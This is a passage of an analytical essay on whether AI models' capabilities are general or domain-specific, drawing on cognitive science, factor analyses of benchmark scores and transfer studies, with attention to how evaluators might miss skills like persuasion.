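The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar view without relying on evolution. His blog post *Irreducible Detail* lists subjects in which general theories are of limited use. For example, there is probably no general way to break every code, so codebreakers need to know many details about particular codes and their weaknesses. Hanson thinks intelligence is like this too. In his view, brains and ordinary software are clever because they contain many powerful tools, none of them fully general, and use many of them on each task. How the tools are organised matters, but usually less than having more and better tools.

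In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson adds that academics like to reduce their subjects to simple essences, but organisms and industries improve through lots of little things. He uses this to argue against the idea that a small project could discover the secret of intelligence and take over the world, since there may be no such secret if competence consists mostly of details.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* objected that if Hanson were right, deep learning couldn't work, because every skill would need its own custom engineering. Engineers ran one training algorithm on the whole network instead of building separate tools for grammar and chemistry. This is a serious problem for the idea that people must build each piece of competence separately. But a network with 100 billion weights is an enormous mass of detail, and gradient descent may be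 an efficient way of collecting it. Hanson could therefore be right that competence consists of many details, even if he is wrong that people must engineer each one.

### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, compared advanced AI to a large company. People learn organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations separately because each subject depends little on the others, and Drexler saw little benefit in merging the daily work of these fields either. AI could grow similarly, as a collection of services that includes the service of developing new ones. *How Lumpy AI Services?* calls this similar to Hanson's own argument, except that Drexler's is about how tasks divide up and Hanson's is about how innovations do.

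Drexler imagines the services as tiles covering a space of possible tasks, with similar tasks close together. The system represents a request as a list of numbers and finds the nearest tile. A request to translate a lease into Portuguese would go to a translation service. A request to forecast next year's olive harvest might fall into a gap, and a slower service that uses more resources would then build a new tile to fill it. From outside, the collection would look like one general intelligence. In Drexler's slides for a 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, "comprehensive" has the same role as "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

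Drexler found it difficult to imagine a single system generalising across the full range of human knowledge. Single models now handle all four subjects in the company example, so the services model has been a poor forecast of what developers would build. But Drexler also argued that putting such different tasks into one black box merely reproduces the division of labour inside it, where it is harder to see. That could be true of today's models, and researchers can check by examining their internals.

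### Paying for each skill

In Epoch AI's "contingent" world, where abilities are independent, progress can still be broad because customers want models that can do many things. But developers have to pay separately for gains on each benchmark, and progress continues only while they can afford to.

The main everyday support for this view is that developers invest heavily in specialised training data, including reinforcement learning environments for particular industries. These environments are simulated workplaces with tasks and a grader. In an accounting environment, a model might reconcile a month of invoices while a program checks the totals. If practice at coding made models good at accounting, developers would have much less reason to pay for accounting environments.

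Epoch AI thinks this spending may be stronger evidence than test scores, but points out that developers could be buying environments and still getting excellent transfer from them. Suppose training on code raises a model's accounting score from 40 to 75, and customers need 95. The developer would still buy the accounting environment, even though training on code had already provided 35 of the 55 points needed. The spending shows that transfer is incomplete, but not how much occurs.

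Epoch AI also quotes the writer Steve Newman, who asks how far developers can get by putting "an insane number of things in distribution", which means training models on examples of nearly everything that people will ask for. If this works, a model that learned its skills separately could end up as broad as one with a single general ability. An evaluator who accepts this view would want to know which training environments the developer had paid for. An environment that rewards a model for closing sales trains persuasion directly, so the model could become persuasive even if it scores low on hacking tests.

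### What the view predicts

If skills are separate, models' scores in different domains rise together because developers spend on all of those domains at once, and the correlation should weaken when a developer concentrates on one. Training on code should help with closely related tasks but not with bargaining. Coding and persuasion should depend on largely different neurons, and ablating either group should mainly harm the skill that depends on it. Developers should also be able to remove a model's hacking skill with little damage to its other skills.

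Supporters of this view need to say in advance where one domain ends and another begins. Otherwise, if practice at coding improved negotiation, they could reply that both skills belong to a single domain, "planning".

A model with separate skills could still be dangerous. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* describes three hypothetical systems that take equal effort to build, with social, spatial and scientific scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5). If a system's power is the product of its scores, their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most uneven system is the most powerful. The numbers are invented, and a participant in the discussion argued that a narrow system has only one way to take over a society, while a general one can look for the easiest. Still, a system with excellent social skills and few others could do a lot of harm, and a hacking test wouldn't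 reveal the danger.

### Problems nobody trained the model on

Models now solve problems that nobody trained them on, which is the best reason to doubt that they acquire skills one at a time. They have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, so their training text can't have contained the proofs. Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability is another example. If every skill needs its own practice, it's hard to see where these abilities came from.

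Supporters can answer that a problem may be new even if the skills it requires are old. A model with 100 separate skills can combine them into 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, far more than its developers could deliberately train. A new proof may combine known techniques in a way nobody had tried. Hacking combines reading code, finding mistakes and carrying out long tasks, which are all part of ordinary software work. Carruthers suggested that language lets people combine the results of modules that deal with different subjects, and a model that writes out its reasoning could do the same.

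Combining separately learned skills is a good explanation for new results in mathematics and hacking, because models have practiced the component skills a great deal. But choosing which of 100 skills to combine, and noticing when a combination isn't working, looks like a skill in its own right. It would be as useful for planning a deception as for planning a proof, which lends some support to the view that capabilities are domain general.

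## The view that separate skills share general parts

On a third view, a mind or network has many specialised parts, plus some general ones that help with almost everything, such as those that choose which skills to combine. A difficult task uses many parts, and two tasks that look unrelated may have several in common. If so, training a model to write better code will also make it somewhat better at negotiating, depending on how much the two tasks share.

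One participant in an online debate about general intelligence agreed that humans never evolved a module for physics, but argued that the mind could still be modular in the way that a toolbox is. A toolbox contains tools like saws and screwdrivers, which each do a small job in many projects, rather than a separate tool for each kind of furniture. Someone with enough different tools can build most kinds of furniture. The comparison leaves out the carpenter, who decides which tool to use next. The human brain seems to have a network that does some of this deciding, as well as specialised networks that resemble the tools.

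### Modules that form through learning

The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith accepted that adults may have modules but doubted that babies do. In *Précis of Beyond modularity* (1994), she proposed that infants begin with slight biases that draw their attention to particular inputs, and that modules form gradually through learning. Reading is a learned skill that resembles a module. Adults recognise written words quickly and automatically, and brain damage can selectively destroy this ability (Thomas and Brady, 2020, *Quo Vadis Modularity in the 2020s?*).

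Karmiloff-Smith studied Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition. People who have it are relatively good at language and at recognising faces, despite a general learning disability. Thomas, Karmiloff-Smith and others found that their language skills are broadly in line with their overall mental age, so a 12-year-old with a mental age of 7 would probably speak more like a 7-year-old. If the condition spared an innate language module, as the relative strength in language could suggest, that module should develop at the normal rate and the child should speak like a 12-year-old. Language may therefore depend on more general abilities while it develops. The finding isn't conclusive, because a genetic condition could also slow down many separate modules at once.

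This account suits neural networks better than the evolutionary arguments do, because it doesn't require modules to be innate. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) reviews simulations in which networks became modular when their goals kept changing but the subproblems within those goals stayed the same. For example, a network might first have to detect whether A and B are both true, and later whether at least one is. A network with separate parts for A and B only needs to change how it combines their results. Pretraining may have a similar effect, since documents on almost every subject require a model to keep track of who did what.

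Karmiloff-Smith also thought that development continues after a child has mastered a skill. Knowledge at first useful only within that skill becomes available for other purposes. For example, a child who already speaks grammatically becomes able to explain a rule of grammar. This could be how separate skills come to share knowledge. But when Thomas tried to build a computational model of the process, it was unclear what would make a system reorganise knowledge that already worked.

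### Using old circuits for new tasks

*Neural reuse* (Anderson, 2010) argues that evolution and learning often put existing brain circuits to new uses instead of building new ones. It distinguishes a circuit's "working", the small operation it performs, from its "uses", the tasks that need that operation. For example, one region that helps people keep track of their fingers also helps them represent numbers. *Neural Reuse in the Evolution and Development of the Brain* (Anderson and Penner-Wilger, 2012) found that 80 tasks activated this region, including tasks involving language, attention and theory of mind. It suggests that all these tasks may need a way to store items in order.

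Brain scans suggest that such reuse is common. Anderson reviewed 1,469 experiments in eleven domains, including vision, emotion, language and mathematics, and found that a typical region of the cortex was active in nine of those domains. Anderson and Penner-Wilger described an analysis with much smaller regions, in which the average fell to five. Some of this fall may reflect a lack of data, because each small region was active in only about ten experiments, compared with 95 for each large one.

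A region that looks general may also contain smaller specialised ones. Researchers have long disagreed about whether Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, is specialised for language or serves many kinds of task. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, scanned 40 people and analysed each brain separately. They found patches that responded to sentences but hardly at all to arithmetic, next to patches that responded more strongly to harder tasks of almost every kind. They concluded that "both ideas are right". This fits the third view well, but suggests that Anderson's counts overstate how many domains a single circuit serves.

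When skills reuse the same parts, training in one domain can help another. Anderson cites a study in which handling objects improved children's reading comprehension. Reuse can also make skills compete. According to *From Action to Cognition* (2021), learning to read gradually takes over part of the left hemisphere that responds to faces, and people who can read respond to faces more strongly on the right.

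If skills share parts, it may be hard to change one skill without affecting others. Carruthers, who allows modules to share parts, compares a modular mind to a hi-fi system whose owner can replace the speakers and keep the tape deck. Anderson thinks the brain is more like a boom box, in which the radio and tape player use the same chips, so improving the radio may change how the tape player works. He concludes that reuse undermines the case for massive modularity, whereas *Beyond modular and non-modular states* (2025) treats reuse as a refinement of that theory. This disagreement is partly about what "module" means. But developers who want to weaken a model's hacking without weakening its ordinary programming need to know how far the two skills depend on the same parts.

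In *Reuse in the brain and elsewhere* (2010), the linguist Björn Lindblom doubts that reuse is a fundamental principle of the brain. He notes that chemistry, genetics and language all reuse small units, and suggests that the cases in the brain may have converged by chance. If so, we can infer little from them about whether a language model reuses its parts, and researchers need to examine the model itself.

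### The multiple demand network

The closest thing in the brain to a general part shared by many skills is the multiple demand network, a set of regions mostly in the frontal and parietal lobes. It becomes more active during many kinds of difficult task, such as holding information in mind, suppressing a habitual response or solving an unfamiliar problem. *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex* (Assem et al., 2020) links the network to the need to select, modify and assemble the steps of a complex task. For example, someone cooking a three-course dinner has to decide what to start first and change the plan if the oven is full, which is a separate ability from knowing how to make pastry.

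Programming relies heavily on the brain's multiple demand network. In *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* (2020), Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues scanned adults while they worked out what short programs would do, or solved the same problems written as sentences. The multiple demand network responded strongly to programs in Python and in a picture-based language for children, but none of its regions was specialised for code. The brain's language network responded weakly or not at all. *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference* (2020) similarly found that code and formal logic activate overlapping regions.

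The same brain regions serve programming, arithmetic and memory for locations, which counts against the view that skills are separate. But the network these regions form doesn't handle every mental task, as a single general ability might. Language has its own network, mostly in the left hemisphere, and thinking about other people's beliefs activates another, which includes an area where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. The shared network also counts against Fodor's expectation that general reasoning has no particular place in the brain.

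Evidence from brain injuries is mixed. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Do we need language to think?* (2018) describes a study of 80 patients. Those with more damage to the multiple demand network had lost more fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Damage to the language network didn't predict this loss, but did predict poor performance on a language task. In *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (2022), Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues tested 227 patients and found that damage to the right frontal lobe lowered fluid intelligence, while damage to the multiple demand network made no difference.

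The second study is larger, but it was not a very good test of the network. Only 23 of the 176 patients with usable scans had no damage there, which left few people for comparison. Cipolotti and colleagues also measured damage to the network as the percentage of each patient's injury that lay inside it. A tiny injury entirely inside the network would count as 100%, while a huge injury that destroyed much more of it might count as 40%. Both studies link fluid intelligence to particular regions, so their results differ more on where the general parts are than on whether the brain has any.

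### Negotiating a contract and debugging a program

Negotiating a contract and debugging a program have little subject matter in common, but they may share several subskills.

| Subskill | Negotiating a contract | Debugging a program | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of state | Which terms each side has accepted | What value each variable has | Yes |
| Planning ahead | Which concession to save for later | Which test to run next | Yes |
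| Checking | Whether a new clause contradicts an old one | Whether a fix breaks something else | Yes |
| Reading the other side | What they want and what they are hiding | Not needed | No |
| Persuading | How to present an offer | Not needed | No |
| Knowledge of contracts | Usual terms and prices | Not needed | No |
| Knowledge of code | Not needed | The language and its common errors | No |

Suppose a negotiation succeeds only if all six of its subskills work, and each works 80% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of success is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If training on debugging raises the three subskills that the two tasks share to 95%, the chance rises to 0.95³ × 0.8³, or about 44%. If one general ability lay behind all six subskills and the training raised them all to 95%, the chance would rise to about 74%. If the two tasks had nothing in common, it would stay at 26%.

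The same training can have almost no visible effect if another subskill is very weak. For example, if persuading works only 10% of the time, training on debugging raises the chance of success from about 3% to 5%. An evaluator could easily conclude that there was no transfer. But if the developer later raises persuading to 80%, the chance of success rises to 44%, compared with 26% without the debugging training. A model that scores badly on manipulation may therefore need only a little more training to become good at it.

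The "yes" entries in the table are guesses. A model could have one mechanism for tracking variables and a completely different one for tracking promises, even though English speakers describe both as "keeping track".

### Transfer and damage

On the third view, practice at debugging should help with tasks that share its subskills, even in a different subject, but not with every difficult task. It should help a model find out why a parcel went missing, because that also involves tracking state and checking explanations. It should help less with memorising the commands of a new programming language, even though the subject is closer to debugging.

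Correlations between test scores are less useful for telling the views apart, because tests that draw on overlapping sets of small abilities will correlate even without a single general ability, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed.

On this view, damaging one part of a model should often hurt several skills, some more than others. Disabling whatever a model uses to infer what the other side thinks and wants should hurt negotiation far more than debugging, while disabling whatever it uses to keep track of a changing situation should hurt both. Human brain injuries often have similarly mixed effects. Fedorenko and colleagues note that damage to Broca's area generally affects both language and more general functions. *Bayesian modelling disentangles language versus executive control disruption in stroke* (2024) identified four patterns of impairment in stroke patients, two of which affected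 both language and executive control, the ability to direct one's own thinking. However, a stroke destroys neighbouring tissue whatever its function, so mixed impairments may only show that two separate systems are close together. Han and colleagues avoided this problem by disabling chosen neurons in a neural network.

### What would count against the view

A critic could object that this view fits any result. If practice at debugging improves negotiation, supporters can say that the two tasks share parts, and if it doesn't, they can say the tasks use different ones. Thomas and Brady make a similar complaint about Fodor's modules. Because a module needs only most of the features on Fodor's list, one missing feature can't refute the theory.

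Supporters can answer the objection by saying in advance what they expect two tasks to share. Anderson and Penner-Wilger did this for the brain, comparing both the regions that different domains use and the connections between those regions, meaning pairs that tend to be active together. Separate modules would produce little overlap in either. A brain that used everything for everything would produce a lot of overlap in both. Reuse would produce a lot of overlap in regions but little in connections, because each domain would combine the same parts differently. They measured overlap as

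D = 2s / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of regions that two domains use and s is the number they have in common. Two domains that each use ten regions and share six have an overlap of 0.6. The actual average was 0.60 for regions, compared with 0.50 in random networks, and 0.09 for connections, compared with 0.14. The results could have contradicted the reuse theory but supported it, although neither figure is very far from chance.

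Researchers could test language models in a similar way. They would list the subskills that each of several dozen pairs of tasks appears to share, train a model on one task from each pair, and measure how much it improved on the other. They would also need to check that the training had improved the listed subskills, and that the second task didn't depend on another subskill the model lacked. One surprising result might only mean they had listed the wrong subskills for that pair. But if pairs with many shared subskills showed no more transfer than pairs with none, the view would be wrong. In that case, strong transfer across all the pairs would favour a single general ability, while almost no transfer in any of them would favour separate skills.

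## Whether benchmark scores rise together, and what that shows

A model that does well on one benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) usually does well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed a similar pattern in people's scores on mental tests, and proposed that a single general intelligence was responsible.

When scores on many tests rise together, researchers summarise the pattern with a general factor, a single statistical quantity that accounts for much of the variation in scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes this summary from an ability that causes the scores. Some psychologists accept the summary but deny that the ability exists. Similarly, a price index is a useful summary of thousands of prices but doesn't make any of them rise.

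### How to extract a general factor

The starting point is a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. Five invented models have these scores:

| Model | Code | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 70 |
| D | 60 | 50 | 90 |
| E | 80 | 70 | 60 |

The next step is to calculate the correlation between each pair of columns, which is 1 if the scores rise together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Here it is 0.95 for code and mathematics, 0.45 for code and law, and 0.25 for mathematics and law. These numbers make up the correlation matrix. When every correlation is positive, as in this case, psychologists call the pattern a "positive manifold".

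The analyst then puts all the tests on the same scale, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and looks for the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always win.) This sum is the first principal component. For the five models it is

0.67 × code + 0.63 × mathematics + 0.39 × law

and its variance is 2.16. The three tests have a total variance of 3, so the first component accounts for 72% of it. A second component, uncorrelated with the first, accounts for 27% and mostly reflects law. The third accounts for the last 1%.

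These percentages depend on the number of tests. If k tests all correlate with each other at r, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (k − 1)r) / k. It is therefore 50% for two unrelated tests and 10% for ten. Many studies use factor analysis, a related method that first removes the variance specific to each test, including measurement error, so percentages from the two methods are only roughly comparable. A test's loading is the strength of its link to a factor.

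### Three factors, then one

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to apply factor analysis to language models. It used the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors described the scores better than one. The comprehension factor, which included answering questions about a passage, accounted for 33% of the variance, the factor for predicting the next word for 31%, and the reasoning factor, which included mathematics, for 17%.

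Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting ordinary text. This is hard to explain if training can only raise or lower one general ability. But 29 models are very few for an analysis of 27 tasks, and the three factors fitted the scores poorly, reaching 0.70 on a common measure of fit for which researchers usually want at least 0.90.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) found that one general factor accounted for 66% of the variance in models' scores on 12 tests. The scores correlated at 0.73 on average. In people, the general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance, and the average correlation is about 0.45 to 0.50. Ilić and Gignac downloaded results for 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates, partly by comparing the models' names, which left 591. They had also expected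 to find four narrower groups of skills, but found only one, which combined reading with factual knowledge.

Some of this difference between models and people comes from the tests. Models don't get tired, so researchers can ask them hundreds of questions and measure each skill very reliably. Ilić and Gignac found a lower average correlation, 0.63, among their six shortest tests. Their 12 tests were also rather alike, since nine came from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and none tested spatial reasoning.

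The one-factor and three-factor results conflict less than they seem to. Burnell and colleagues' three factors correlated with each other (0.22 to 0.51), so one could extract a general factor from them too. The same scores can often be described either as several related abilities or as one general ability plus some narrower ones, so the number of factors in a study is partly the analyst's choice.

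### The Epoch Capabilities Index and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI checked whether different benchmarks rank models in the same order. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

Kearns (2025), *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains why the gap between these last two figures matters. If mathematics tests measure mathematical skill in particular, they should correlate more strongly with each other than with a history quiz. Otherwise, they may only measure how good a model is at benchmarks. In Epoch AI's data the gap is just 0.11, so a coding test predicts a model's rank in mathematics almost as well as another mathematics test does.

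Epoch AI uses this agreement to justify the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. With α = 1, a model 2 units above a benchmark's difficulty should score 88%, and a model 1 unit below it should score 27%. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the published scores. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, gets 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, gets 150.

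Each model has only one C, so the index assumes a single dimension. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low number even if it is excellent in its own field. It also calculates separate versions of the index for mathematics, software and hacking. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155, for example, does better in mathematics than its other scores would suggest.

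The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ and adds that people design and choose benchmarks to distinguish between models that exist now or will exist soon. So the index partly reflects what test designers found worth measuring. If they mostly test skills that developers are already working on, scores will tend to rise together even if the skills are unrelated.

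To see what a single number leaves out, Epoch AI also ran a principal component analysis. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. The second was so small that it was only borderline statistically significant. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or does office tasks, and negative weights to tests of video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness".

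Anthropic had concentrated on coding and on getting models to carry out long tasks, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for its "contingent" world, where developers must work on each ability separately. Many models lacked scores on some tests, so Epoch AI filled each gap using the scores of the five most similar models. This may have made models look more alike than they are.

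### Analyses from 2026

Larger samples still give one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

Krakauer looked at how the pattern has changed over time, using 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. The analysis by period used four tests, one of general knowledge, two of mathematics and one of code:

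| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The last period began when developers released the first models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1. Krakauer suggests that these models began to outperform others on problems where a long search helps, while other models still did about as well on tests of broad recall. People who think models' skills are separate would expect the correlation between scores to weaken like this once developers began concentrating on one kind of task.

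But the last figure comes from only four models. With so few, the first component would usually account for more than half of the variance by chance, even if the four tests were unrelated. Krakauer says the data can't confirm a second factor. When Krakauer instead added models to a single pool in order of release, the first component still accounted for 93% of the variance once all the models were included.

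Krakauer also removed the first component from five tests. Seven of the ten correlations among the remaining scores were negative, with an average of −0.24. The method produces most of this pattern automatically, so it is weak evidence that models trade one skill off against another. The five tests had almost equal weights in the first component, so once it is removed, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. A model that is above average on some tests must then be below average on others, and the correlations among five tests will average about −1/4 whatever the models are like.

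Scores on hard mathematics and graduate-level science were still positively correlated (0.59), as were scores on school arithmetic and short programming tasks (0.53). Scores on arithmetic and graduate-level science had a strong negative correlation (−0.80). The benchmarks therefore grouped into long, difficult problems and routine ones, rather than into mathematics and other subjects.

A September 2026 extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model four scores instead of one. They represent performance on abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long tasks, and older kinds of benchmark questions. The extension also includes human scores. Most people find the abstract puzzles easy but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do well on the science questions and poorly on the puzzles, so no single scale can rank people and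 models correctly on both.

Four skill ratings predicted held-out benchmark scores much better than a single rating did. However, only 6% of model-benchmark pairs had scores, and repeated runs of the analysis gave different sets of skills until the analysts added assumptions. These included that experts are at least as good as average people at everything, and that each new release in a model family is probably better than the last. The four skills are therefore a plausible description of the scores, but not the only possible one.

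### Three ways to get a correlation of 0.73

Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between benchmark scores, and Epoch AI found a median of 0.73. If tests of programming and bargaining also correlated at 0.73, there would be at least three very different possible reasons.

One possible explanation for the correlation between the two tests is that a single ability underlies both skills. If so, and each test has a loading of 0.854 on that ability, their correlation is 0.854 × 0.854, or 0.73.

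Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that test scores can correlate without a general ability. In his sampling theory, a mind contains many small, independent elements, and each test draws on a random selection of them. Suppose there are 1,000 elements and each test uses 730. A programming test and a bargaining test will share about 533 elements, because the bargaining test will use about 73% of the programming test's 730. The correlation between their scores is the shared part divided by the whole, 533/730, or about 0.73. It comes entirely from the overlap, and no element is more general than any other.

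The skills may also have nothing in common except the developer's budget for data and computing power, as with the four hypothetical models described earlier. If differences in budget contribute 73 points of variance to each score, and unrelated differences contribute another 27, the correlation between the scores is 73/100, or 0.73.

With ten tests like these, the first component would account for about 76% of the variance in all three cases, very close to what Haznitrama and colleagues found. More tests or more models of the same kind wouldn't help to tell the explanations apart. Training a model on code and measuring whether its bargaining improves would help. If the two skills shared only a budget, the training wouldn't improve its bargaining.

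### Models of different ages and sizes

Many studies combine models released years apart, which inflates the correlations between scores. Suppose half the models in a sample are from 2023 and average 30 on both programming and bargaining, while the other half are from 2025 and average 60 on both. The yearly averages have a spread, or standard deviation, of 15. Within each year, scores on each skill have a spread of 5, and programming and bargaining scores are uncorrelated.

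The scores on each test have a variance of 15² + 5², or 250, of which the two tests share 15², or 225. The correlation across the whole sample is therefore 225/250, or 0.9, even though it is zero within each year.

Epoch AI says this effect applies to its own figures. One of its benchmarks has scores for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Another benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings have more chance to differ from those of the others.

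Krakauer tried to correct for the models' age by estimating how fast scores on each test rose over time and subtracting that trend. For 19 models on five tests, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Models that scored above the trend on one test still tended to do so on the others. So progress over time explains some, but not most, of the general factor.

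Models released in the same month can still differ greatly in size. Kearns studied 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks and used the number of parameters to predict each model's score. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns removed the effect of size. An ordinary factor analysis of the same scores produced a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variance. When Kearns included size in the analysis, three factors replaced it, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the general factor Ilić and Gignac found is best explained as a stand-in for size.

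Kearns's three factors don't divide neatly into technical and social skills. The largest involved counting, reading simple formulas and recognising sentiment. The next involved logical deduction, but also detecting sarcasm and judging what caused an event. The smallest involved following a situation as it changes, for example when people swap objects several times. Tracking such changes is one of the subskills that negotiating and debugging might share, and these results suggest that models can differ in it separately from their other skills.

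But removing the effect of size may not be the right correction. If bigger models score higher because they have more of one general ability, removing the effect of size also removes much of that ability. The fall from 0.64 to 0.48 could result from this, or from size raising many unrelated skills at once. The remaining 0.48 is ambiguous too, because models of the same size differ in the amount and quality of their training data.

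Studying only similar models can mislead in the opposite direction, by hiding an ability that the tests share. Suppose one ability underlies both programming and bargaining and varies across models with a spread of 15, while each test adds unrelated variation with a spread of 5. The correlation is 0.9, as before. If a researcher looks only at the leading models, whose ability has a spread of 5, the correlation falls to 25/50, or 0.5, although the models work in the same way. Krakauer's lower figures for recent models could partly reflect this, especially because some of the tests had become so easy that the best models all scored close to 100%.

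### Traits that don't follow the factor

Epoch AI suggests testing for a general ability by finding an unusual benchmark that models haven't trained on and checking whether scores on it correlate with scores on other benchmarks. This is hard because outsiders don't know what is in the training data. Haznitrama and colleagues tried something similar with tests that psychologists use on people. One was Raven's matrices, which involves working out which shape completes a pattern. Models' scores on the picture version had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average on standard benchmarks.

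That result comes from ten models at most, and it may reflect vision more than reasoning. On text versions of the psychological tests, the best models matched or beat people. Across all the tests together, the correlation with standard benchmarks was 0.86. A model may therefore have strong general ability and still fail a particular test because it can't read the picture.

Leading models differ even more in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions and lets them say they don't know. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all responses that weren't correct, which also include partial answers and cases where the model declined to answer. According to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the lowest rate is 4%, for two of Google's Gemini 4 models. Another leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, appears to have a rate above 50%.

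Even a small model can have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B, which has about 1.7 billion parameters judging by its name, has a rate of 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the most correct answers, 79%, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, it answered about 12% of the questions wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. Its rank on correct answers alone would not have been enough to predict how often it guesses.

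The pattern has also changed over time. When the test was new, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led overall because it rarely gave wrong answers, while xAI's Grok 4 gave more correct ones. This suggests that guessing depends a lot on how developers train each model. Guessing is also at least partly a propensity, since a model may guess when it could have recognised that it didn't know. These rates are therefore weak evidence against a general capability, but they do show that a general factor poorly predicts how a model will behave.

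Capabilities can also rise together and remain at very different levels. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more for software, mathematics contests and science questions, and horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen.

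Yet the horizons for software and computer use were doubling at similar rates, so computer use was about two years behind. A correlation can't show this gap, because it stays the same if every score for one skill is divided by 50. The two skills could have been almost perfectly correlated even if models could handle programming tasks that took hours but only computer-use tasks that took a couple of minutes. Self-driving improved more slowly, with its horizon doubling roughly every 20 months.

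The gap in computer use may reflect a single weak subskill rather than the lack of a separate "computer use" ability. On one of the benchmarks, 75% of the failures its designers examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks. These horizon estimates are from 2025 and models have improved since, but METR (2026) still reported that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that the organisation's own tasks are mostly limited to software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

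### The missing social and strategic tests

Almost none of the tests behind these general factors involve dealing with other people. Krakauer's main analysis used tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science and code. Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests covered mathematics, history, common sense and professional knowledge. Kearns's tasks included detecting sarcasm, which requires some social understanding, but a model can recognise sarcasm without being able to influence anyone.

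Current benchmark batteries are much broader in some ways. Artificial Analysis lists about forty evaluations, including ones on legal work, medical records, physics research and product videos. The evaluations closest to social skill are simulated customer support for a bank and a telephone company, conversations about health, and a measure of how models communicate. None mainly tests negotiation, persuasion or deception.

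Another reason the Epoch Capabilities Index leaves out strategic skill is that its formula requires scores between 0 and 1. Epoch AI therefore excludes benchmarks that rate models by having them compete, as chess ratings do. Competition is the most natural way to measure how well a model plans against an opponent, but the index could not include a model's rating from a bargaining tournament in that form.

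Thomson's theory shows how much this could matter. Suppose that every technical test draws on 730 of the same 1,000 elements, as before. Bargaining also uses 730 elements, but only 365 come from that pool, and the other 365 are used only in dealing with people. Bargaining then shares about 266 elements with each technical test, so its correlation with each is 266/730, or about 0.36, half the correlation between two technical tests. The technical tests would still correlate with each other at 0.73 and produce the same strong general factor. An evaluator who had only those tests could not tell whether their correlation with bargaining was 0.73, 0.36 or zero.

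## Whether training in mathematics or code improves other technical skills

Researchers can test whether skills transfer by training a copy of a model in one domain, such as mathematics, and giving the copy and the original the same tests in many domains. The two models differ only in that training, so if the copy is better at science, the mathematics training is the likely cause. A correlation between models' coding and science scores is harder to interpret because it has many possible causes.

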